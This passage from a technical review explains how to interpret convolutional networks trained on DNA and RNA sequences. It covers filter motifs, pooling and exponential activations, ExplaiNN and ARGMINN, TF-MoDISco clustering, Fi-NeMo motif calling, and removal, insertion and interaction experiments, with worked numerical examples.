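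Counting also has a weakness, because the result depends on the scanned sequences as well as the filter. Suppose a filter is seven letters wide but has nonzero weights only in its first three rows, which match TGA. In regions bound by AP-1, many TGAs belong to AP-1 sites, so the logo could show most of TGASTCA even though the filter ignores the last four letters. Scanning random sequences instead would reveal this. The risk is probably greatest when the stretches come only from positive sequences, as Zhang and Hamada's did.

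Motifs are harder to read from filters trained on proteins because proteins have twenty letters. *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation* points out that there are 8,000 possible words of three amino acids, so each is rare in random training sequences and a filter seldom learns a clear pattern. The study therefore builds each motif from no more than the ten words that activate the filter most.

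### Motifs spread over several filters

A network has a distributed representation of a motif when no single filter holds all of it. Basset's twelve filters for CTCF are an example. Koo and Eddy explain how this can happen in a network that has one first-layer filter for CAC and another for GTG, and must distinguish three patterns: CACGTG, GTGCAC, and CAC and GTG with any three letters between them. If max-pooling keeps one value for every three letters, a second-layer filter can still detect which half comes first and roughly how far apart they are, so it can assemble the whole motif. If pooling keeps one value for every twenty letters, all three patterns can look the same to the second layer, because the pooled values show only that both halves are somewhere in the block.

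First-layer filters stay partial once the second layer can combine the halves of a motif, because learning the whole motif would not lower the error further. With large pooling blocks, the network can't predict well unless each first-layer filter holds a whole motif.

Koo and Eddy tested this on 25,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters, each with one to five sites drawn from the motifs of 12 transcription factors. The task was to predict which factors' motifs were present. All the networks in the main comparison had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters wide, and a second convolutional layer. When the first pooling block was larger, the second was smaller, so the final layers always received the same number of inputs. They repeated the experiment on real 1,000-letter sequences bound by at least one of the same factors, and used the motif-comparison program Tomtom to match filters to motifs:

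| First pooling block | AUC, artificial data | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif | AUC, real data | Filters matching a motif of the 12 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 1% | 0.918 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 1% | 0.911 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% | 0.907 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 99% | 97% | 0.903 | 75% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% | 0.903 | 75% |
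| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% | 0.889 | 74% |

(The third and fourth columns are for the artificial data.)

The filters went from almost useless to almost perfect while the AUC on the artificial data barely changed. On real data, the most accurate of these networks had the least readable filters.

Several variations support the explanation. With a pooling block of 2, narrowing the second-layer filters from five positions to one prevented them from combining parts of motifs, and the share of first-layer filters that matched a planted motif rose from 1% to 75%. In the network without early pooling, whole motifs appeared in the second layer, where 85% of the filters matched one. They could be read there only because no pooling came before that layer, since pooling hides the exact position of each activation.

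Whether filters learn readable motifs depends on pooling size as well as filter width. Among filters nine letters wide, 98% matched a planted motif when the pooling block was 25, but only 3% did when it was 4. None of the filters three letters wide matched a planted motif, yet the network reached an AUC of 0.97 with a pooling block of 2. With a block of 50, its AUC was only 0.65, because the later layers could no longer make up for the short filters.

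Readable designs can detect only as many patterns as they have filters, which probably explains their slightly lower accuracy on real data. Increasing the number of filters from 30 to 120 in the network with a pooling block of 25 raised its AUC from 0.903 to 0.920. It is unclear whether the filters stayed readable, because the match rates that Koo and Eddy give for the larger networks on real data are identical to those on artificial data, which looks like a copying error.

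The table also shows why a database match is weak evidence. Without pooling, 24% of filters matched some JASPAR motif, but almost none matched one that was in the data. At the Tomtom cutoff used in this study, up to one in ten random filters would match. In the human version of Zhang and Hamada's network, which recognises a chemical mark on RNA, 18 of the 256 filters matched a known motif. At their cutoff, up to 13 could have matched by chance.

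### Exponential activations

Koo and Ploenzke got readable filters without large pooling blocks by replacing the ReLU in the first layer with an exponential function. In the eight-letter network, TGA scores 4 after adding the bias, TCA scores 1 and the other words score −5. The ReLU turns these into 4, 1 and 0. The exponential turns them into 55, 2.7 and 0.007, so the output for the full match is twenty times that for the partial match instead of four times. They argue that the exponential would amplify any response to background too much for later layers to correct, so training has to produce filters that respond strongly to one pattern and hardly at all to anything else.

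They tested three networks on the same kind of artificial data as before, training each ten times. With exponential activations, 94% of filters matched a planted motif in the network with a pooling block of 2, and 95% did in a deeper network with four convolutional layers. With the ReLU, almost none did in either network. On real sequences bound by the 12 factors, 58% of the deeper network's filters matched a motif with the exponential and 1% with the ReLU. In a version of Basset, replacing the ReLU with the exponential raised the share of filters matching any JASPAR motif from 37% to 62%, while the average precision barely changed (0.486 and 0.489).

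Large outputs alone don't explain the effect, because a ReLU with a slope of 400 gave no improvement. Reshaping other activation functions to resemble the exponential for inputs between −4 and 4 did help.

The same study compared importance scores with the known positions of planted motifs. The task was to recognise sequences containing at least three motifs from a set belonging to five proteins. One deep network, with sigmoid activations in its first layer, classified sequences more accurately than a shallow network, but its saliency maps agreed much less with the planted positions. Networks with exponential activations gave the best maps with every scoring method tested, including ISM. Since ISM directly measures how the model's output responds to mutations, at least part of the noise in the maps must come from the model.

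*Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics* (Ghotra, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that both design rules also apply when recurrent, attention or transformer layers follow the convolutions. With small pooling blocks and a ReLU, those later layers helped assemble motifs from parts. With large blocks or exponential activations, first-layer filters represented whole motifs, and networks with such filters had more reliable saliency maps. The data were artificial, and the results come from the best three of ten training runs because the deepest networks sometimes failed to train.

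### Which filters affect the output

A filter can hold a perfect motif and still have no effect on the prediction, because later layers may give it little or no weight. Activity is therefore a poor way to rank filters. *Deciphering RNA modification and post-transcriptional regulation with NetRNApan* ranks them by how much more strongly they respond to positive sequences than to negative ones. This finds patterns that differ between the classes, but a filter for G and C would rank highly whenever the positives are GC-rich, even if later layers gave it no weight. The number of filters that hold a motif isn't a good measure of the motif's importance either. Koo and Eddy found that this number varied between motifs even though no class was over-represented in their artificial data, and they suggest that some motifs are easier to find from random starting weights.

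A better way, called nullification, is to switch off one filter at a time by fixing its output at a constant, then record the average change in the logit across the sequences. Switching off the TGA filter in the eight-letter network lowers the logit from 1.5 to −1, so its effect there is 2.5. The constant is usually zero, but the filter's average output seems safer, particularly with exponential activations, which are never exactly zero.

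*Deepprune* builds this into the network by multiplying each filter's highest activation by a mask, which removes filters with little effect on performance. However, ranking filters by their effect on performance can give a different order from ranking them by their effect on the output. A motif that occurs in 1% of sequences may decide the prediction for every one of those sequences and still hardly change the overall accuracy. A filter's effect is therefore worth measuring both on all sequences and on only those that activate it.

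Nullification, like single mutations, can miss important features that are redundant. If two filters detect the same motif and the network needs only one, switching off either one alone changes nothing. *Integrating protein and DNA embeddings* describes a network in which 36 of 320 filters matched CTCF, so removing any one of them would probably have little effect. Grouping filters with similar motifs and switching off each group together is a better test.

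### ExplaiNN

Some researchers have instead built networks whose filters are easy to read and rank. The best known is ExplaiNN, which Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues (2023), in *ExplaiNN*, designed as a set of separate small networks called units. Each unit has a single filter with an exponential activation, followed by max-pooling and two fully connected layers that reduce the result to one number. The output for class c is

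f(c) = β(c) + Σ w(c, u) · g(u),

where g(u) is the output of unit u, w(c, u) is its weight for that class and β(c) is a constant. No later layer can assemble a motif from two filters, and the contribution of each unit is simply its output times its weight.

A unit's weight alone can be misleading. In a model of the binding of 50 transcription factors, several units with CTCF-like filters had negative weights for CTCF, which would suggest that the motif prevents binding. But these units' outputs were so small that they contributed almost nothing. Novakovsky and colleagues therefore rank units by the median of output times weight, calculated over correctly predicted sequences that activate the filter. In a separate test with one 100-unit model for each of 163 factors, the motif that best identified bound sequences came from one of the ten top-ranked units for 139 of the factors.

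The motifs of the 50 factors fall into 33 distinct types. ExplaiNN recovered 19 of them with 100 units and 21 with 300. DanQ, a more complex network with convolutional and recurrent layers, recovered 19 from its filters and 20 when its importance scores were clustered with TF-MoDISco. ExplaiNN was more accurate than an ordinary network with three convolutional layers and almost as accurate as DanQ.

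ExplaiNN's main limitation is that it can't represent interactions between different motifs. Novakovsky and colleagues showed this by comparing it with DeepSTARR, a convolutional network that predicts the activity of fly enhancers. When they moved one motif towards another in random DNA, DeepSTARR's output depended on the distance between them, but ExplaiNN's did not. ExplaiNN could learn the effect of two copies of the same motif, because both pass through the same unit. The correlation between its predictions and the measured activity was 0.61 for one class of enhancers and 0.71 for another, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for DeepSTARR. Comparing the two kinds of network is therefore a useful test of how much interactions between motifs matter in a dataset.

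Starting with known motifs doesn't guarantee readable filters. In one study, researchers subtracted 0.25 from each letter's frequency in JASPAR motifs and used the results as starting weights. When these weights were fixed, the models predicted chromatin accessibility in mouse immune cells poorly. When training could change them, accuracy improved greatly, but more than 35% of the filters no longer matched their original motif. One filter that began as TFAP2C ended up resembling EBF1, which is important in B cells. The motifs therefore have to be derived again after training, because the starting labels are no longer reliable.

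### ARGMINN

ARGMINN keeps its filters readable with a penalty during training and still allows interactions between them. Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, designed it to have one filter per motif and one motif per filter. At each position, the penalty finds the most active filter, a, and checks every other filter, b, that is active nearby. If both have weights on the same letters of the sequence, it adds

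(activation of b) × (sum of a's absolute weights there) × (sum of b's absolute weights there).

Suppose the TGA filter matches at position 2, and a similar filter for GAC matches at position 3 with an activation of 3. The two matches share the letters G and A. Each filter's absolute weights add up to 10 over those two letters, so the penalty is 3 × 10 × 10 = 300. If the second filter had zero weights for G and A, the penalty would be zero. A second penalty shrinks all the filter weights, which removes unnecessary ones.

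The filter outputs then go to attention layers, which select positions and combine information from them, so the network can learn how motifs depend on one another. Tseng and colleagues compared ARGMINN with an ordinary convolutional network and ExplaiNN, using the same number of filters in each. The totals below cover six artificial datasets and five real ones:

| | Ordinary network | ExplaiNN | ARGMINN |
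|---|---|---|---|
| Planted motifs found, of 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Times found, counting duplicates | 18 | 25 | 11 |
| Patterns matching no planted motif | 22 | 13 | 0 |
| Relevant motifs found in real data, of 18 | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| Patterns matching no relevant motif | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Average AUC, artificial data | 0.928 | 0.953 | 0.966 |
| Average AUC, real data | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

ARGMINN's advantage is clear on the artificial data and smaller on the real data, where the list of relevant motifs is also less certain. Tseng and colleagues compiled that list from motifs that at least one method had found and that the literature supported, so a motif that every method missed doesn't lower any method's score. They also kept the best of three training runs by test accuracy, which slightly inflates all the AUCs.

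ARGMINN loses little accuracy on real data. Tseng and colleagues attribute the loss to signals such as GC content, which help prediction but are harder for ARGMINN to use. If they are right, some of the loss is desirable. ExplaiNN had the highest AUC on all five real datasets, so its inability to combine different motifs did little harm there.

Adding up a separate contribution for each motif, as ExplaiNN does, can cause errors when the rule requires particular pairs. Suppose a sequence is positive if it contains motifs A and B, or C and D, but not any other pair. ExplaiNN's scores for AB and CD have the same total as its scores for AC and BD, so no cutoff can put both AB and CD above it and both AC and BD below it. The protein REST has a similar requirement, because the two halves of its site must occur in the right order and orientation. On artificial data designed to test this, ARGMINN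 classified 90.9% of sequences correctly and ExplaiNN 73.4%.

The penalty also made the filters of an ordinary convolutional network cleaner and less redundant, so one can use it without the rest of ARGMINN. It assumes that each letter belongs to at most one motif, which may be wrong where two proteins recognise overlapping sites. Motifs can still overlap in such cases if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

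ARGMINN's attention scores are meant to show where the motifs are in each sequence. On the artificial data, 91–100% of the sites marked by the scores were correct. On four real datasets, only 19–33% of the marked sites overlapped binding sites from an independent experiment, compared with 20–47% of the sites found by scanning the sequences with ARGMINN's own motifs.

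## Clustering importance peaks into motifs and locating them

Importance scores can show a whole motif even when no single filter holds all of it, because the scores combine the effects of every unit in the network. The usual program for recovering such motifs, TF-MoDISco, groups similar importance peaks, lines them up and averages them. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) were early users of it in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. Another program, Fi-NeMo, can then find where each motif occurs.

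### Scores for absent letters

An AP-1 site can be TGACTCA or TGAGTCA. A model may treat the two alike, but the middle importance score belongs to C in one and to G in the other, so comparing the scores directly would show a mismatch. TF-MoDISco therefore also uses hypothetical scores, which estimate how important each other letter would be if it replaced the one in the sequence.

With gradient times input, the hypothetical scores are simply the gradients. The eight-letter network responds to TGA, and position 7 of its input is the C in the partial match TCA. The hypothetical scores there are 1 for G and −0.5 for the other letters, which shows that a G would complete the pattern. Shrikumar and colleagues compare this to autocomplete. With DeepLIFT, a letter's hypothetical score is its multiplier minus the multiplier of the letter in the reference.

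These estimates assume that the gradients or multipliers stay the same after the change, which isn't always true, as the earlier comparison of gradients with ISM showed.

### Comparing importance peaks

With 20,000 importance peaks there are about 200 million pairs, too many to compare with a slow method, so TF-MoDISco first compares them roughly using gapped k-mers, short words with some positions left open. For example, both AP-1 sites contain TGA·TCA, where the dot can be any letter. The program scores each word by adding up the hypothetical scores of its letters wherever it occurs in the importance peak. Two importance peaks are similar if their lists of word scores point in nearly the same direction (high cosine similarity), in either orientation of the DNA. This step is specific to DNA, so clustering protein sequences would require a replacement.

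Each importance peak then gets a finer comparison with its 500 nearest neighbours. The program slides one along the other, requiring an overlap of at least 70%, and keeps the best alignment. Shrikumar and colleagues first measured similarity by correlation, but found that a single large score could dominate it. They give this example:

| Scores | Positions that agree with the first row | Correlation with the first row | Continuous Jaccard similarity |
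|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1 | | | |
| 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| −1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1 | 6 | 0.87 | 7/11 = 0.64 |

Correlation multiplies the scores at each position, so the pair of 4s contributes 16 before centring, while a pair of −1s contributes only 1. The continuous Jaccard similarity instead divides the shared score by the total:

J(x, y) = Σ min(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|) · sign(xᵢ) · sign(yᵢ) / Σ max(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|).

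In the second row, the only shared score is 4, and the larger magnitudes add up to 11. In the third row, the shared scores add up to 7. Whether six small agreements should count for more than one large one depends on how noisy the scores are. Shrikumar and colleagues argue that scores from individual sequences are noisy enough to justify giving the six small agreements more weight.

The program compares both the actual and the hypothetical scores. It first scales each set to make its absolute values add up to 1, so a weak site and a strong site with the same pattern count as identical.

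### From groups to motifs

The program discards any importance peak whose rough and fine similarities have a rank correlation below 0.15, because such peaks tend to be noise. A weak motif may have many more near matches than a strong one, so the program also adjusts the similarities for local density. After this adjustment, roughly the ten nearest neighbours of each peak count as close.

Next, a method such as Leiden clustering treats the importance peaks as points in a network and looks for groups with stronger links inside them than chance would produce. The result depends on the random seed, so Shrikumar and colleagues run it with 50 seeds and keep the best grouping. The remaining steps turn the groups into motifs:

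1. Start with the importance peak that has the highest total importance in its group, align the others to it one by one, and average them.
2. Trim ends that few importance peaks support, standardise the length, and cluster again, because the new edges may include letters that the first round missed.
3. Try to split each group in two. If the two averages have a correlation below 0.8, keep them apart.
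4. Merge motifs with a correlation above 0.84 to 0.90. The exact cutoff depends on how tightly packed the groups are.
5. Disband groups with fewer than 30 members and move each member to the most similar remaining motif, if the similarity is above 0.2.
6. Add ten letters to each side to show any pattern in the flanks.

Correlation works better in steps 3 and 4 than it did for single importance peaks, because averaging has removed much of the noise.

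The current program, tfmodisco-lite, keeps most of this procedure. The original could explain several outputs together and group importance peaks by which outputs they raised or lowered, whereas the new version only separates positive peaks from negative ones. It uses Leiden clustering and reports subpatterns, smaller groups within each motif. Version 1.0.0 was meant to give the same results as the original, but results from version 2.0.0 onwards can differ slightly because of bug fixes and a change in sorting. On an ATAC-seq dataset with up to 100,000 importance peaks, the original took 5 hours and used 35 GB of memory, while version 2.0.0 took a little over 1.5 hours and used 8 GB.

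### Contribution weight matrices

TF-MoDISco describes each motif with two matrices. One gives the frequency of each letter at each position. The other is the contribution weight matrix (CWM), the average importance score of each letter at each position, counting zero wherever the letter is absent. Suppose 100 aligned importance peaks have these letters at three of their positions:

| Position | Letters present | Average score when present | Frequency | CWM |
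|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T in all 100 | 0.9 | T 1.0 | T 0.9 |
| 2 | A in 90 | 0.02 | A 0.9 | A 0.018 |
| 3 | C in 50, G in 50 | C 0.6, G 0.2 | C 0.5, G 0.5 | C 0.3, G 0.1 |

The A at position 2 would be prominent in a sequence logo, although it hardly affects the model's output. At position 3, the frequencies don't show the model's preference for C. The CWM combines frequency with importance, so its 0.3 for C could also come from a C that is always present and always scores 0.3. Comparing the two matrices or looking at the average hypothetical scores distinguishes these cases.

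A CWM also shows whether a motif raises or lowers the output, which frequencies can't. In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) trained ChromBPNet models on fetal cell types and found both positive and negative motifs for the transcription factors NFY and YY1.

### Motifs from enrichment tools

Programs such as MEME and HOMER look for patterns that are more common in a set of sequences than in a background set or than expected by chance. They don't use the classifier, so the motifs they find in bound regions describe the data and can include patterns that don't affect the classifier's predictions. If MEME finds a motif that TF-MoDISco doesn't, the model may not have learned it, or the importance scoring or clustering may have missed it.

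One can also run these programs on the importance peaks alone. A results page from Stanford University reports that they generally work much better this way. MEME's second-best motif had an E-value (the number of equally good motifs expected by chance) of 6 × 10⁻⁷¹ in bound regions, and between 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ and 3 × 10⁻²⁹⁶ in importance peaks. But MEME found eight motifs with E-values below 0.05 in the regions and only three or four in the importance peaks. The model may not use some of the missing motifs, but one can't tell from these numbers.

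### Finding the instances of each motif

TF-MoDISco lists the importance peaks it used to build each motif, but the list is incomplete because the program discards some peaks and often works with a limited number of them. Finding all instances of a motif requires going back to the sequences.

The simplest way to locate a motif is to scan the sequence for matches to it. tangermeme's *Inspecting what Cis-Regulatory Features a Model Has Learned* did this with 2,193 motifs in 11,443 regions bound by GATA2. It found 18.6 million matches, about 1,600 per region, and none of the five most frequent motifs was a GATA motif. After it dropped matches with a total importance score of 0.01 or less, the ten most frequent were all GATA motifs, with 9,107 to 10,414 matches each. These matches must be largely the same sites counted under different motif names. A match can also pass the cutoff because it overlaps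 part of a neighboring important site.

Scanning the importance scores with a CWM uses the model's scores directly, but similar CWMs will still match the same site. Fi-NeMo makes them compete. It tries to reconstruct all the importance scores in a region from as few motif instances as possible. Kundaje Lab's *finemo.hitcaller*, the documented source code, amounts to minimising

½ Σ [S(i, a) − x(i, a) · Σ c(m, t) · g(m, t) · W(m, i − t + 1, a)]² + λ Σ c(m, t), with every c(m, t) ≥ 0.

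The outer sum in the first term runs over positions i and letters a, and the other sums run over motifs m and starting positions t. S holds the region's importance scores, divided by their root mean square. W is the trimmed CWM, x is the one-hot encoding, and the factor g shrinks where the local scores are large. The first term measures how badly the reconstruction fits, and the second penalises the coefficients c, which makes most of them zero. (The documentation omits the ½, but the code's update step implies it.) Each coefficient above zero marks an instance of motif m starting at t. The program then discards instances whose cosine similarity to the CWM is below λ.

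For example, suppose two neighbouring letters have scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and two CWMs have values of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) for those letters. Their cosine similarities to the scores are 1 and 0.96, so a CWM scan with a cutoff of 0.9 would report both. If we ignore the rescaling by g and keep λ at its default of 0.7, Fi-NeMo reports only the first motif. It gives that motif a coefficient of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which leaves scores of 0.42 and 0.56 unexplained. The second motif's match to these remaining scores is 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.672, which is less than λ, so its coefficient is zero.

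The competition can also remove real instances. A composite motif contains the sites of two proteins, and if it explains the scores well, its two halves get no instances of their own. Liu and colleagues therefore ran Fi-NeMo once with all 834 motifs and again with 436 after removing the composites, then combined the results. As a check, they averaged the scores at each motif's instances in each cell type and discarded those instances if the average correlated below 0.9 with the original CWM.

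| Method | What it over-calls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence match | Sites that the model ignores | Weak matches that matter in their context |
| Sequence match with an importance cutoff | One site under several names | Redundant sites with low scores |
| CWM scan | Similar motifs at the same site | Sites whose scores don't resemble the average |
| Fi-NeMo | Noise with the right shape | Halves of composites, and motifs not on its list |

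Fi-NeMo can report noise as motif instances, even in regions where the model predicts almost nothing, because it responds to the shape of the importance scores and not their absolute size. Kundaje Lab's *Fi-NeMo*, the program's manual, recommends filtering the instances by importance afterwards. It suggests a λ of about 0.6 for ChIP-seq, or 0.8 to 0.9 for fewer, more certain instances. The program can also report how many of TF-MoDISco's original importance peaks it recovered, which is a quick test for missed sites.

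### Two recent analyses

In *CREsted*, Kempynck, De Winter and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional model of DNA accessibility in human blood cells. For each cell type, they scored the 1,000 most specific regions and ran tfmodisco-lite on the central 1,000 letters, with a limit of 20,000 importance peaks. They then merged similar motifs across cell types. The merged motifs included those of eight known regulators: PAX5, EBF1 and POU2F2 for B cells; GATA3, RUNX1 and ETS1 for T cells; and SPI1 and CEBPA for monocytes.

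Kempynck and colleagues compared the importance peaks assigned to these eight factors with ChIP-seq data. Averaged over score cutoffs and factors, 75% of the importance peaks were inside a region bound by the assigned factor. This is good evidence that the motifs are relevant, but weak evidence that their positions are exact, because an importance peak counted as correct anywhere in the bound region. Many bound regions had no matching importance peak. They suggest that the protein often binds these regions indirectly. Consistent with this, recall was much higher for sites with predicted direct binding, except for GATA3. Two enrichment tools found similar motifs but were less accurate at locating their instances.

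Liu and colleagues worked on a larger scale, allowing up to 1,000,000 importance peaks of each sign per cell type and searching the central 400 letters of each region. This gave 6,362 motifs across 189 cell types. Automatic merging reduced these to 834, and manual checks cut them to 508, of which 493 raised accessibility and 15 lowered it. More than half were composites. With λ set to 0.8, Fi-NeMo found an average of 839,544 motif instances per cell type.

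### Common failures and their signs

**Rare motifs.** If a motif accounts for 0.1% of importance peaks, a representative sample of 20,000 peaks contains about 20 of them, too few for the minimum group size of 30. A sample of 1,000,000 contains about 1,000. The example command in tfmodisco-lite's manual limits the sample to 2,000 peaks, which the manual recommends only for a first test. If some motifs have barely more members than the minimum, others may have fallen below it, and repeating the run with a higher limit will show whether new ones appear. Using too few sequences can also cause rare motifs to be missed. In *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training*, motifs from first-layer filters matched known motifs better than TF-MoDISco's did, possibly because TF-MoDISco used only the positive test sequences.

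When two motifs end up in one group, the average has blurred positions and the subpatterns look different from each other. When one motif ends up in several groups, the list contains near-copies that differ by a shift or a flanking letter. Liu and colleagues had to merge some near-copies by hand after automatic merging. Counting motifs is therefore a poor way to compare what two models have learned.

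**Repeats and low-complexity runs.** Liu and colleagues excluded ten cell types whose models had mostly learned simple patterns, such as runs of one letter, and flagged 107 of the 834 merged motifs as simple, noisy or dominated by CG pairs. Copies of mobile DNA are harder to recognise because they can contain real binding sites. Typically, the frequency matrix shows nearly the same sequence in every instance across the whole motif, while the CWM is high at only a few positions. Finding most of the instances in annotated repeats would confirm that the motif comes from a repeat.

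The motifs found can depend on the clustering settings, which vary between studies. *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers* used 15-letter windows with 5-letter flanks, a false discovery rate of 15% and a minimum group size of 60. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) used the same windows and flanks, but a false discovery rate of 5%. Kempynck and colleagues used different similarity thresholds for merging motifs in their mouse brain, blood and cancer analyses. Such choices may suit the data, but a motif that appears only with one group of settings deserves less trust. Short windows can also split a long motif, such as CTCF's, into pieces.

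**Misleading negative motifs.** A negative CWM from a model with many classes is weak evidence of a repressor. In the mouse brain model of Kempynck and colleagues, one motif raised the predictions for inhibitory neurons and lowered those for excitatory neurons. They suspect that the model lowered the excitatory predictions because the motif is an activating site in inhibitory neurons, although a protein that binds the motif could instead close DNA in excitatory neurons.

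A CWM is an average, so it can hide how a motif's importance depends on context. If a motif scores 1.0 beside a partner and 0.2 without one, and half of its instances have the partner, the CWM shows 0.6, which describes neither case. Because the program scales importance peaks before comparing them, it tends to group both kinds together. The average also excludes sites the model doesn't use, so a CWM can look strong even if the motif matters in only a small share of the places where it occurs. Plotting the total importance of every sequence match, including the low-scoring ones, reveals both problems.

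## Testing motifs by removing, inserting and moving them

Editing sequences and measuring how the model's output changes can show how much a motif affects the output, whether that effect requires another motif, and whether the order of the two matters. An importance map (the importance scores of one sequence) can't show that two motifs depend on each other, because it gives each position its own score. A list of motifs covers many sequences but shows only which patterns recur.

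Liu, Zeng and Gifford (2019), in *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks*, give an example of an interaction between patterns that maps miss. They trained a network on artificial sequences containing some of the patterns CAGGTC, GCTCAT and CGCTTG. A sequence was positive if it had CAGGTC and exactly one of the other two. The network learned this rule well (AUC 0.985). But for a negative sequence with all three patterns, DeepLIFT and two gradient methods each gave the three scores of the same sign, as if the patterns worked together. Removing one pattern at a time would reveal the rule, because removing either GCTCAT or CGCTTG should make the prediction positive, while removing CAGGTC should not.

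### Removing a motif

Removal tests whether a motif is necessary for the prediction on a particular sequence. Cutting letters out, or setting them to zero, is a poor way to do this. Koo and Ploenzke (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, warn that the model may behave erratically on such inputs because it never trained on them. They suggest putting random letters in the motif's place and repeating this many times. The effect of removal is then

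R = f(x) − (1/K) Σ f(x with random replacement k),

where f is the model's output, preferably the logit, and the sum runs over K replacements. A single replacement isn't enough, because it could create a new motif by accident.

Shuffling the site's own letters is a common alternative, but it can fail on short sites. Only three arrangements of the AP-1 site TGACTCA keep its letter pairs: TCTGACA, TCACTGA and TGACTCA itself. If each is equally likely, a shuffle that keeps letter pairs leaves the site intact a third of the time. Shuffling a wider window avoids this. Schreiber shuffled the 45 letters around a ten-letter insert to remove it. But shuffling a wide window may also destroy a neighbouring motif, so it helps to check the window for other motifs.

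Redundant copies of a motif can hide its effect here just as they do with single mutations, so one should remove each copy alone and then all of them together. Even a large effect applies only to that sequence, and a claim that the model generally needs the motif requires repeating the test on many sequences that contain it. (Deleting single positions in order of their scores is a different procedure, which tests the scores.)

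### Inserting a motif into many backgrounds

Insertion tests whether a motif is sufficient to change the prediction without the rest of its natural sequence. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, turned earlier experiments of this kind into a general method. They estimate the global importance of a pattern φ at position i as

I(φ, i) = (1/N) Σ [f(xₙ with φ at i) − f(xₙ)],

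where x₁ to x_N are background sequences. The pattern replaces the letters that were there, so the length stays the same. Each difference in the sum is a local effect, and their average is the global effect.

Here is an imaginary example with four backgrounds:

| Background | Logit before | Logit after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant in it | −2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Nothing relevant in it | −2.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
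| Already has a copy of the motif | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Has a motif that blocks this one | −1.8 | −1.6 | 0.2 |

The average is 1.6. Someone who had tried only the third background would conclude that the motif hardly matters. The average of four is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.75. With 1,000 backgrounds that vary as much, the standard error would be about 0.05. The individual differences are worth plotting too, because none of the four is close to 1.6.

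Koo and colleagues tested the method on ResidualBind, a convolutional network that predicts how strongly a protein binds short pieces of RNA, where the letter U replaces T. One protein, RBFOX1, recognises UGCAUG. ISM had shown that some sequences without a perfect site also got high predictions, apparently because they had several weak ones. To test this, they inserted one, two or three copies of UGCAUG into 1,000 backgrounds, then did the same with the weaker site AGAAUG. Each extra copy raised the prediction by about the same amount, so the model was adding up the effects of the sites.

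The method can also find motifs. When the team inserted every possible six-letter word, UGCAUG had the largest effect. Testing all 4,096 words with 1,000 backgrounds takes about four million predictions, so this exhaustive search is practical only for short patterns.

*TSPTFBS 2.0* applied the method to classifiers of transcription factor binding in plants. For each motif from TF-MoDISco, it inserted the best-matching sequence at five positions in 1,000 negative examples and averaged the changes in predicted probability. Averaging is sensible if the effect of position is not of interest, but it would hide a motif that works only in the middle of the sequence. *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024) extends such experiments to whole regulatory elements, using Enformer, a large model of gene activity.

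Removal and insertion are most informative together:

| Removing it from real sequences | Inserting it into random ones | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output falls | Output rises | The motif works on its own |
| Output falls | No change | It needs a partner or a particular context |
| No change | Output rises | The real sequences have a substitute for it |
| No change | No change | The model doesn't use it, or only in contexts not tested |

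A motif's effect can depend on its context. The protein VTS1, for example, binds GCUGG mainly when the motif is in the unpaired loop at the end of a hairpin, which forms where RNA folds back on itself. Koo and colleagues found the motif in sequences with both high and low predictions. In both, the surrounding letters also had considerable importance scores, which looked like noise. They then inserted GCUGGC into either the loop or the paired stem of sequences designed to fold into a hairpin. The prediction was higher with the motif in the loop than in the stem or at the same positions in random RNA. The model had therefore learned something about folding from the letters alone, and the scores of the surrounding letters probably reflected this.

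*Explainable AI–Guided Virtual Experiments Reveal How DNA Sequence Context Shapes Gene Regulation* separates the effects of motifs from those of their context by moving the same arrangement of motifs into other sequences.

### Two motifs at once

Two motifs interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Measuring this takes four predictions per background. Suppose the outputs are 0.1 with neither motif, 0.2 with A, 0.3 with B and 0.9 with both. A alone adds 0.1 and B alone adds 0.2, so without an interaction we would expect 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4 with both. The interaction is the remaining 0.5:

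f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither) = 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5.

A negative result usually means that the motifs can substitute for each other. If either motif alone raises the output from 0 to 1 and both together also give 1, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In a real sequence, removing A, B, both or neither gives the four outputs needed for this calculation.

The measured interaction depends on whether it is calculated from probabilities or logits. Suppose the logit is −4 with neither motif and each motif adds 2. The effects are additive on the logit scale, but the probability is 0.02 with neither motif, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both, which gives an apparent interaction of 0.28 that comes entirely from the sigmoid. It is safer to repeat the calculation with logits. In the first example, adding the effects on the logit scale predicts a probability of 0.49 with both motifs,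 far below 0.9, so the motifs interact on either scale.

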